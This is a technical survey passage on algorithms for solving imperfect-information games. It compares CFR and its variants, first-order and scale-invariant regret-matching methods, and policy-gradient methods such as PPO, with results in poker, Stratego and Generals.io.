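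When player 1 holds the jack, CFR starts iteration 2 with a regret of −1/8 for checking, which offsets part of the regret that checking gains in that iteration. With the reset, the regrets after iteration 2 would be 1/8 for betting and 1/3 for checking, and player 1 would check with probability 8/11 in iteration 3 instead of 5/8. The reset therefore lets an action that has done badly return quickly once it becomes good.

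CFR+ still reacts slowly to a large early mistake. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. After a uniform first choice, the actions with payoffs 0 and 1 each have a regret of about 333,333, and the learner needs 471,407 more iterations to settle on the better one. Under regret matching, each iteration increases the difference between these two regrets by 1 but leaves the length of the regret vector almost unchanged, at √2 × 333,333 ≈ 471,400. The learner settles only when the regret of the worse action reaches zero, which happens when the difference equals that length.

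Linear CFR weights iteration t by t in the regrets as well as in the average strategy, which cuts the number to 970. Discounted CFR allows separate discount rates for positive regrets, negative regrets and the average strategy.

| Variant | Positive regrets | Negative regrets | Weight of iteration t in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| CFR+ | Kept | Reset to zero | t, or t² in Brown and Sandholm's tests |
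| Linear CFR | Multiplied by t/(t + 1) | Multiplied by t/(t + 1) | t |
| Discounted CFR | Multiplied by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) | Halved | t² |

With these settings, discounted CFR beat CFR+ in every game Brown and Sandholm tested, including parts of no-limit hold'em. They chose the settings by experiment because the theory is little help in choosing them. The proven bound for discounted CFR is no better than CFR's. Combining linear CFR with the reset to zero gives the same bound as linear CFR, but it performed worse than either change alone.

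Predictive CFR+ applies the idea behind the optimistic gradient method to CFR+. Before choosing a strategy, each learner adds a forecast of the next regrets to its accumulated regrets, usually using the most recent regrets as the forecast. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) tested the algorithm on 18 games. It converged much faster than CFR+ and the linear and discounted variants in every game except two poker games, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more.

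### First-order methods with tree-shaped regularisers

The sequence form is a bilinear zero-sum game, so plain gradient ascent can cycle, and the corrected updates described earlier apply. Arkadi Nemirovski's 2004 mirror-prox method is the extragradient method with a regulariser that defines the distance between strategies. The average of its trial points approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T.

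Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique, from 2005, reaches the same rate by smoothing best responses. Let d₁ and d₂ be regularisers with values between 0 and D₁ and between 0 and D₂, and define

f(x) = min over y of [xᵀAy + μ₂d₂(y)]
φ(y) = max over x of [xᵀAy − μ₁d₁(x)]

Without smoothing, the best-response value φ(y) is never below f(x), and their difference is the duality gap. Smoothing raises f by at most μ₂D₂ and lowers φ by at most μ₁D₁. If the solver keeps the smoothed f(x) at or above the smoothed φ(y), the duality gap is at most μ₁D₁ + μ₂D₂. Each iteration reduces one of the smoothing parameters and adjusts the strategies so that this condition still holds. Over T iterations, the parameters can shrink like 1/T, and the gap shrinks with them.

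Both methods repeatedly maximise a linear function minus a regulariser over the sequence-form polytope. If the regulariser is the squared length, each step requires a slow projection onto the polytope. In 2010 Samid Hoda and colleagues used regularisers built around the structure of the game tree. The best-known, dilated entropy, is a sum over information sets. Each term is the negative entropy of the strategy at that set times the player's own probability of reaching it, often with an extra weight.

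A solver can then work upwards from the last decisions, as in the search for a best response. With the same gradient for the jack, a smoothing parameter of 1 and no extra weights, folding and calling at the last decision get probabilities proportional to e^(−1/2) and e^(−1), or 0.62 and 0.38. The solver passes up the value log(e^(−1/2) + e^(−1)) = −0.026, which brings the total value of checking to −0.526. Betting is worth −0.5, so player 1 bets 51% of the time. The split is nearly even because the regulariser rewards randomness at both decisions. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, player 1 bets 99% of the time.

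CFR uses the same gradient. It adds the entry for checking to the average of the two entries below it, which gives −1/2 − 3/4 = −1.25, the payoff in the table for iteration 1. CFR is therefore a first-order method, since it uses only payoff gradients. Its specialised part is the use of the tree to split one long gradient into separate small problems.

### Magnetic mirror descent against CFR

Magnetic mirror descent, which pulls strategies towards a reference strategy, can run on the whole sequence form or separately at every information set. Sokota and colleagues proved a linear convergence rate for the first version, with dilated entropy, in sequential games. They compared the second version, which has no such proof, with CFR. This second version needs only the expected payoff of each action once a player has reached the information set, so it resembles ordinary reinforcement learning.

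The experiments used four games: Kuhn poker, a hidden-information version of Hex on a 2×2 board, liar's dice with four-sided dice, and Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds. The game trees range from 54 to 9,300 nodes. The experiments tested both variants described earlier, one with a weakening pull and one with a trailing reference strategy.

CFR+ performed best overall, and both variants did about as well as ordinary CFR or better. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularised learning method took 200,000 iterations to reach about the same value. Uniform play in this game has an exploitability of 2.37, according to Reddi and colleagues.

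These results required some tuning. The variant with the weakening pull used different schedules in different games, whereas CFR and CFR+ have no step size to choose. The trailing variant used the same settings in all four games and sometimes converged much faster. When the algorithms estimated payoffs from sampled play, sampled CFR generally did better than magnetic mirror descent with the simplest estimates, though the two sampled differently.

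### Why the better proven rate lost

Mirror-prox and the excessive gap technique guarantee an error of order 1/T after T iterations, while CFR and CFR+ guarantee only 1/√T. Yet *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) describes the 1/T methods as promising on large games but says they still perform worse than the regret-matching family as games grow.

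This is partly because the bounds describe the worst case. Brown and Sandholm note that CFR+ usually converges faster than 1/T in practice, although they give a 2×2 matrix game in which it converges more slowly.

Step sizes probably explain more. The 1/T guarantees require steps small enough for the largest payoffs in the game, but gradients vary greatly in size across the game tree. An information set that the opponent's strategy rarely reaches has tiny counterfactual values, so a step size that is safe near the start of the game barely changes the strategy at that information set. Regret matching avoids this problem because its strategies stay the same when all the values at an information set are multiplied by the same constant.

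Sokota and colleagues' experiments show how much this scaling matters. In one version of magnetic mirror descent, they multiplied each step by the probability of reaching the information set. To remain competitive in Leduc poker, this version needed an initial step size of 500, compared with 1 for the version without that factor.

Zhang and colleagues make the connection with gradient ascent explicit. Let r be the regret vector at one information set and u the values of its actions. When negative regrets are reset to zero, regret matching changes the strategy x to approximately

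x′ ≈ max(x + η(u − u · x), 0), with η = 1/‖r‖₁

where ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the regrets. This is close to a projected gradient step whose size adjusts itself at every information set. In the example with a payoff of −1,000,000, the early mistake creates huge regrets and therefore tiny steps.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues replaced regret matching at each information set with an optimistic gradient method whose step size shrinks according to how wrong its past predictions were. It performed about as well as their best regret-matching method in most games. This is good evidence that gradient ascent had performed worse because of its step sizes, and that regret matching is not essential. But they kept CFR's division of the tree, so the result does not suggest that a gradient method could ignore the game's structure.

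### Scale-invariant regret matching

Predictive regret matching can be slow because its regret vector can become shorter. Without predictions, the new regrets are at right angles to the positive part of the old ones, so the vector's length never falls. Predictions change the strategy and break this relationship. A shorter vector means larger steps, which make the player's strategy erratic and harder for the opponent to predict. In the zero-sum game with payoffs

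| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

the average strategy then converges no faster than about 1/√T in numerical tests.

IREG-PRM+, a method by Zhang and colleagues, prevents this. After adding a prediction to the regrets, it subtracts a single number from every entry, chosen to keep the length of the positive part unchanged. It gets the prediction from a trial step, as the extragradient method does. They proved that in zero-sum matrix games each player's total regret stays below a constant, so the average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T. At least one of the first T strategy profiles also has an error of order 1/√T or less. The method has no step size to tune.

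For sequential games, the proof requires an equilibrium in which each player's own strategy allows every one of that player's information sets to be reached with positive probability. Kuhn poker has one, because player 1 can check every card with positive probability. No such equilibrium exists if a player can reach some decision only by making a mistake. The constants in the bounds also grow as the smallest of these probabilities shrinks, so the guarantee may be weak in large games.

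Zhang and colleagues tested discounted CFR, predictive CFR+, the new method and the adaptive gradient method on the 3×3 game above, Kuhn and Leduc poker, liar's dice, and small versions of Goofspiel and Battleship. No algorithm was best in all six games. Most of the new variants appeared to converge at a linear rate in the last iterate and eventually overtook discounted CFR. The only exception was the average strategy in Leduc poker, where discounted CFR stayed slightly ahead. Zhang and colleagues compared the algorithms by number of gradient evaluations rather than running time. Because predictive and discounted CFR take less time per iteration, the new variants' advantage in running time may be smaller than the curves suggest.

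The trial step doubles the number of gradient evaluations, and in all six games the best variant per gradient evaluation omitted it. The original proof did not cover variants without the trial step. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, October 2026) proves the same rates when players reuse the previous payoffs, whether they update together or in turn. It shows that any growth in the regret vector makes later steps smaller, which eventually stops the growth. The result extends to CFR under the same condition on the equilibrium.

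Other recent work explains why the last iterates converge quickly, though so far only for matrix games. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that the version with a trial step converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) derives a linear rate for the version without a trial step, provided that the step size settles below a threshold and every unused action is strictly worse than the used ones.

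Their formulas show that the method is closely related to optimistic gradient ascent. When the players move simultaneously, each round multiplies the error by 1/√2 at best, the same factor as the formula for the optimistic gradient method gives in the xy game at η = 1/2. In 240 random games, the predicted rates matched the observed ones, and all 163 games with a unique mixed equilibrium met the step-size condition. The median speed was 0.72 times that of optimistic gradient ascent with a hand-tuned step size, so avoiding the tuning requires about 40% more rounds.

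No comparable theorem explains the linear convergence that Zhang and colleagues observed in sequential games. In these games, each learner's payoffs depend on strategies at many other information sets, some of which may be reached only after moves that equilibrium players never make.

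## Large hidden-information games: policy gradients and game-specific deep learning

CFR and its variants store a table with a regret for every action at every information set. The largest games have far too many information sets for such a table. Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game for three players, has at least 10⁵³, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Programs for these games replace the table with a neural network that takes what a player knows as input and returns a probability for each action. The network is trained by playing against itself, and it must then play well in situations that did not come up in training.

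### Estimating a gradient from sampled games

A player's expected payoff is an average over every way the game can go, but a sampled game shows only one of them. Policy gradient methods therefore estimate the slope from the actions the player happened to take. At each decision they compute

A(a) · ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of the chosen action a and the gradient is with respect to the network's parameters. A(a) is the action's advantage, meaning its expected payoff minus the average payoff under the current strategy. If we add these products over a player's decisions and average over many games, we get the gradient of that player's expected payoff.

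In the earlier Kuhn poker example with uniformly random play, player 1's advantages with the jack are 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of betting to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the slope of log π is 0.5 for betting and −0.5 for checking. Multiplying each action's advantage by its slope gives 0.1875 in both cases, which is the true slope of the expected payoff.

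In a real game the advantages are unknown, so the program has to estimate them. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the payoff from each position, and the program estimates the advantages by comparing these predictions with what happened.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, reuses each batch of games for several updates. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its probability when the program sampled the games. PPO maximises the average of

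min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.1, the player above has no incentive to raise the probability of betting beyond 0.55 until the next batch. The limit is useful because the sampled games reflect the old strategy, so they become less informative as the new one moves away from it.

Most versions of PPO can also add an entropy bonus, which rewards random play. The bonus encourages exploration in single-player tasks, and in zero-sum games it also acts like the uniform magnet in magnetic mirror descent, which stops the players from cycling. Rudolph and colleagues tested a deep-learning version of magnetic mirror descent, which is PPO with one extra penalty for diverging from the previous strategy.

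### Rivals derived from game theory

Because plain policy gradients can cycle, many researchers preferred to adapt algorithms that come with convergence guarantees.

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), from 2016, trains one network to find a best response to the opponent and another to imitate the first network's past behaviour. The second network approximates the average strategy, which is the strategy that the guarantee for fictitious play covers.

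Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from 2017, is the double oracle algorithm with learned best responses. It keeps a collection of networks, plays them against one another to fill in a payoff matrix, solves the matrix, and trains a new network against the resulting mixture. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the algorithm may need many rounds.

CFR is harder to adapt because a program that learns regrets from sampled games has to divide each regret by the probability of sampling its line of play. If a line contains five moves, each sampled with probability 1/5, this multiplies the regret by 5⁵ = 3,125, and networks learn poorly from numbers that vary so widely. ESCHER, from 2023, avoids this division by learning the value of each position and sampling from a fixed, uniformly random strategy. Rudolph and colleagues point out that such sampling may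 not cover the relevant lines of play well.

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) is a policy gradient method, though an unusual one. It uses the moving magnet described earlier, replacing the reference strategy with the current one each time play settles.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues compared these four methods with PPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains the critic partly in separate phases. They hypothesised that well-tuned generic policy gradient methods do at least as well as the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR.

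Four of the five games use a 3×3 board on which players can't see each other's moves. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players try to get three in a row, and in dark Hex, each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose again, except in the "abrupt" version of each game, where the player loses the turn. The fifth game is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player.

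For each game and algorithm, they drew 50 random settings and trained each with three random seeds. Most settings multiplied a default value by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They then retrained the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that a lucky seed in the first stage could not inflate the final results. The first stage had 5,250 runs and the second had 1,750. Each run lasted 10 million steps, less than half the number of information sets in either abrupt game, so a trained network had to choose actions in many situations it had never seen.

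The three generic policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

PSRO did worst in most of the board games. Exploitability in these games runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect opponent wins every game playing either side. The median PSRO setting scored 0.99 or higher in all four board games, and only about a tenth of the settings scored below a cutoff that ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 depending on the game. Training each best response for longer made the results worse, probably because fewer responses then fit into the 10 million steps.

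Dark Hex was a partial exception, since several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds. The first player can always win this game with a deterministic strategy, so a single best response can be enough. This also makes dark Hex a weak test of whether an algorithm can learn to randomise.

Matches between the trained networks gave a similar ranking. The table shows Rudolph and colleagues' results for PPO. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side moves first in half the games.

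| Game | Information sets (millions) | PPO against NFSP | PPO against ESCHER | PPO against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Hex cannot end in a draw, so an average of 0.52 in dark Hex means that PPO won 76% of its games against ESCHER. When two of the generic policy gradient methods played each other, the average was at most 0.03 in every game.

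### What tabular solvers achieve on the same games

These games are large for research benchmarks but still small enough for tabular solvers, which Rudolph and colleagues also ran on the four board games. The exploitability after 512 iterations provides a baseline for judging the deep-learning results.

| Game | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
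| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.0296 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.193 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0108 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 | 0.102 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0162 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.287 |

In dark Hex, every solver was below 0.000001.

Magnetic mirror descent with a neural network reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex after 10 million steps. The best tabular solver's exploitability is more than 300 times lower in both games. The true gap may be larger, because approximate exploitability usually comes from training an opponent, which may not find the best response.

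The tabular solvers probably needed more computation, but not vastly more. Computing the gradients takes 30 to 90 seconds on a multi-core machine, so 512 iterations would take roughly 4 to 13 hours. The average deep-learning run used about 49 processor hours. The solvers also required more programming. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such games, ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes when computing a best response in any of the five games, so Rudolph and colleagues had to write code that never stores the full payoff matrix.

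Policy gradients beat the deep-learning adaptations of CFR, but CFR itself is far more accurate than policy gradients if a game fits in memory and someone is willing to write this code.

The slow convergence of fictitious play also helps explain why NFSP and PSRO struggled. Even with exact best responses, fictitious play still has an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 after 512 iterations in the three games in the table. NFSP approximates fictitious play with imperfect best responses.

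### How far the comparison reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis but do not establish it. Four of the five games are similar, and they expect the ranking to differ in other games. They tested only one algorithm from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Better settings may also exist outside the range they searched. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking.

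The default settings may also have favoured policy gradients. The default entropy coefficient, 0.05, came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent that had included two of these five games. Most of NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Multiplying those defaults by at most 8 may not reach good values for games thousands of times larger.

The entropy coefficient had a large effect. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who used PPO as a baseline with default settings would therefore have seen it perform badly, which may explain much of its poor reputation in these games.

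This matters for interpreting a benchmark that seems to contradict the study. Reddi and colleagues trained PPO on Kuhn and Leduc poker for 10 million samples and found that its exploitability tended to oscillate. Combining PPO with NFSP gave better results in both games, though still well short of equilibrium in Leduc poker. PPO with a weak entropy bonus would be expected to oscillate, so this result contradicts Rudolph and colleagues only if the two studies used bonuses of similar strength. The games also differ greatly in size, and playing a large game well depends on reasonable play at millions of unfamiliar information sets rather than, as in a small game, on precise probabilities at a few that recur often.

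Tuning is a practical problem in larger games. Rudolph and colleagues could choose settings by exact exploitability, but nobody can compute that for Stratego or full-size poker. For those games, researchers must rely on match results or on settings that worked in smaller games.

### Noise from random play

PPO's estimates also have a weakness specific to games with mixed equilibria. The standard advantage estimator, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the critic's prediction errors after an action. Each error is the immediate payoff plus the predicted value of the next position, minus the predicted value of the current one. Later errors get weights λ, λ², and so on, usually with λ = 0.95.

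In matching pennies, suppose the first player chooses heads and the second, without seeing this, chooses at random. Both players are at equilibrium, so every position is worth 0 and the advantage of heads is 0. But the second player's choice makes the payoff 1 or −1, so the estimate is 0.95 or −0.95. The estimate is correct on average, but its noise is almost as large as the biggest possible payoff, even with a perfect critic. In most single-player tasks this noise fades as the strategy becomes less random, but in a game with a mixed equilibrium it persists because the players must keep randomising.

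*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* corrects this with a critic that predicts values for actions as well as positions. When the second player chooses tails, the critic already predicts −1, so the payoff matches the prediction and the estimate stays at exactly 0. The paper proves that a sufficiently accurate critic of this kind gives a smaller squared error than GAE with a perfect critic, as long as some later decision involves a random choice between actions of different value.

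PPO with this change, called variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), had exploitability more than 15% lower than tuned versions of PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. The test covered the two abrupt board games and liar's dice, with five seeds each, and the change added about 5% to the computation. The baselines also did better than in Rudolph and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because they were trained for longer. Each run used about 4.1 million games, or at least 20 million moves in the board games.

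In Dou Dizhu, VRPO beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by an average of 0.152 points per game over 100,000 deals. Training took 55 hours on four graphics processors. PerfectDou also learned by policy gradient, so the result shows progress within that approach rather than an advantage over game-theoretic methods. The VRPO program also relied on a game-specific design that splits each play into smaller decisions with at most 35 options, whereas PerfectDou chose from up to 27,472 options at once.

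### When random play misses the decisions that matter

A policy gradient can learn only from positions that occur in the sampled games. In the board games above, random moves quickly lead to a win or a loss. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) presents games in which random moves do not quickly lead to either.

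They started with Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel, a game of repeated simultaneous bids. To choose an action, a player must walk across a grid to the square that represents it, with only just enough steps to get there. A player who doesn't arrive in time forfeits the game, which is worse than any ordinary loss. The strategic problem is unchanged, so exploitability is still easy to compute, but random play almost never reaches the target. If half of all moves lead towards it, a random walk of 20 steps succeeds about once in a million attempts.

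Without the grid, PPO with a tuned regulariser reached low exploitability in both games. In Goofspiel with 10-step walks, it stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6. With 20-step walks it stayed at about 6, having learned essentially nothing. Stronger randomisation does not solve this, because the player needs a long sequence of correct moves before any of them helps.

Lanier and colleagues solved it by starting some training games from positions in 1,000 recorded games. The recorded players walked correctly but chose their cards at random, so the recordings showed where the important decisions were but not how to make them well. With these starts, exploitability fell much further in both games.

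Starting training games from recorded positions can change the equilibrium in games with hidden information. Suppose player 2 must guess a hidden choice by player 1, and each option is equally common in the recordings. If training games start just after that choice, player 2 learns to expect the recorded frequencies instead of player 1's actual strategy. Lanier and colleagues designed a game to show this, and exploitability stayed above 0.7 when every training game began from a recorded position. Starting half the games from the beginning, and giving the network the type of start as an input, largely removed the bias.

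### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the opponent. In 2022, Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind used R-NaD to train a program called DeepNash to play it. DeepNash learned only from self-play and did not search ahead during play. It reached a top-three ranking on Gravon, an online platform with many expert players.

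Samuel Sokota and colleagues went further in 2025 with Ataraxos, which plays at a clearly superhuman level and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It combines a regularised policy gradient method with search during play, so the learned strategy accounts for only part of its strength.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) is the clearest test of plain policy gradients. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general, seeing only the cells near their own territory. The program used PPO with an entropy bonus and always trained against its current self, not a collection of past opponents. It used no human games or search, and its only reward was for winning or losing.

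After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month deployment and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, a program with about thirty hand-written plans that had been the top bot until recently.

The training needed help with exploration because, at normal starting distances, a random player hardly ever captures the opponent's general and so has almost nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues first placed the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the distance in five stages, up to 17 to 28 cells. This is milder help than Lanier and colleagues' recorded positions provide, but it required knowing what makes the game easier.

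Averaging the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations also made the program stronger. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint of three large runs, by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. Averaging parameters has no guarantee, as explained earlier, and Straka and colleagues leave open why it works.

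The Stratego and Generals.io results do not measure exploitability. A program can beat every human it plays and still lose consistently to an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. The results therefore show that policy gradients can produce very strong strategies in huge games, but not how close those strategies are to equilibrium.

### Poker

Specialised methods have their strongest record in poker. Libratus and DeepStack, the programs that beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, both used CFR and recomputed their strategy for the current part of the game during play. ReBeL, from 2020, combines this kind of search with values learned through self-play.

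Reddi and colleagues compared ReBeL with a combination of PPO and NFSP in two-player hold'em. The combination typically lost to a copy of ReBeL trained on 5 million samples, despite training on twice as many. ReBeL had the advantage of access to the game's rules, which let it search. The comparison did not include plain PPO.

A policy gradient program has since come closer. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that VRPO played a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot, a strong program based on CFR, and won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with an uncertainty of 19. Always folding would lose 750 thousandths per hand, as in limit hold'em. If the uncertainty is one standard error, as it is for the paper's Dou Dizhu results, the lead is only about 1.7 standard errors above zero, and the paper does not call it a decisive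 win.

VRPO achieved this without search or bet sizes copied from an existing solution, after about 63 hours of training on four GPUs. That is impressive for a general method, but Slumbot is a weaker test than professional players or a program that searches during play. The evidence in no-limit hold'em is therefore still stronger for specialised methods with search.

### What theory guarantees for policy gradients

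Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of individual actions instead of the sequence form's variables. A payoff is not concave in those probabilities, so most of the convergence theorems described earlier do not apply.

Suppose a player earns 1 by first checking and then calling, and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities of checking and calling are a and b, the expected payoff is ab. At a = b = 0, the slopes of the payoff with respect to a and b are both zero, so gradient ascent stops, although the player could earn 1 by raising both probabilities to 1.

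The problem disappears if both probabilities stay above some positive number γ. The most the player could gain is

1 − ab = (1 − a) + a(1 − b) ≤ [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]/γ

The bracket on the right is the player's predicted gain from moving to a = b = 1, based on the two slopes. So if the predicted gain is almost zero, the player can gain almost nothing, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a bad strategy. Optimisation theorists call this property gradient dominance. The factor 1/γ accounts for decisions that are rarely reached, and it can become very large in games with many moves.

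Fivos Kalogiannis and Gabriele Farina used this property in 2025 to prove that regularised policy gradients converge in two-player zero-sum sequential games with hidden information. They showed that a suitable regulariser strengthens gradient dominance, so that the remaining gain is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. When the opponent's strategy is fixed, each player's payoff then behaves much like a strongly concave function, even though it isn't concave. If the players take turns to update, the last iterate reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium, using a number of steps and sampled games that grows polynomially in 1/ε and the size of the game. The result covers updates to the probabilities themselves and to the parameters of a softmax, which turns arbitrary numbers into probabilities, as in the last layer of a neural network.

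Mingyang Liu and colleagues had also proved convergence for regularised policy gradient methods, in time polynomial in the number of states.

The algorithm in Kalogiannis and Farina's theorem differs from PPO in several ways. Its players take turns updating their strategies, whereas self-play with PPO usually updates one shared network for both sides at once. It follows the gradient directly, without clipping or a learned critic. Most importantly, it has separate parameters for every information set, so changing the strategy in one situation leaves all others unchanged, while any update to a neural network can affect play in every situation. A bound polynomial in the size of the game is also of little practical use when the game has 10⁵³ information sets.

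The theorem therefore shows that lack of concavity is not a fundamental obstacle and that regularisation can give convergence without averaging, but it does not cover the programs that play Stratego, Generals.io or poker. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that no general convergence theorem exists for PPO or its variants with neural networks.
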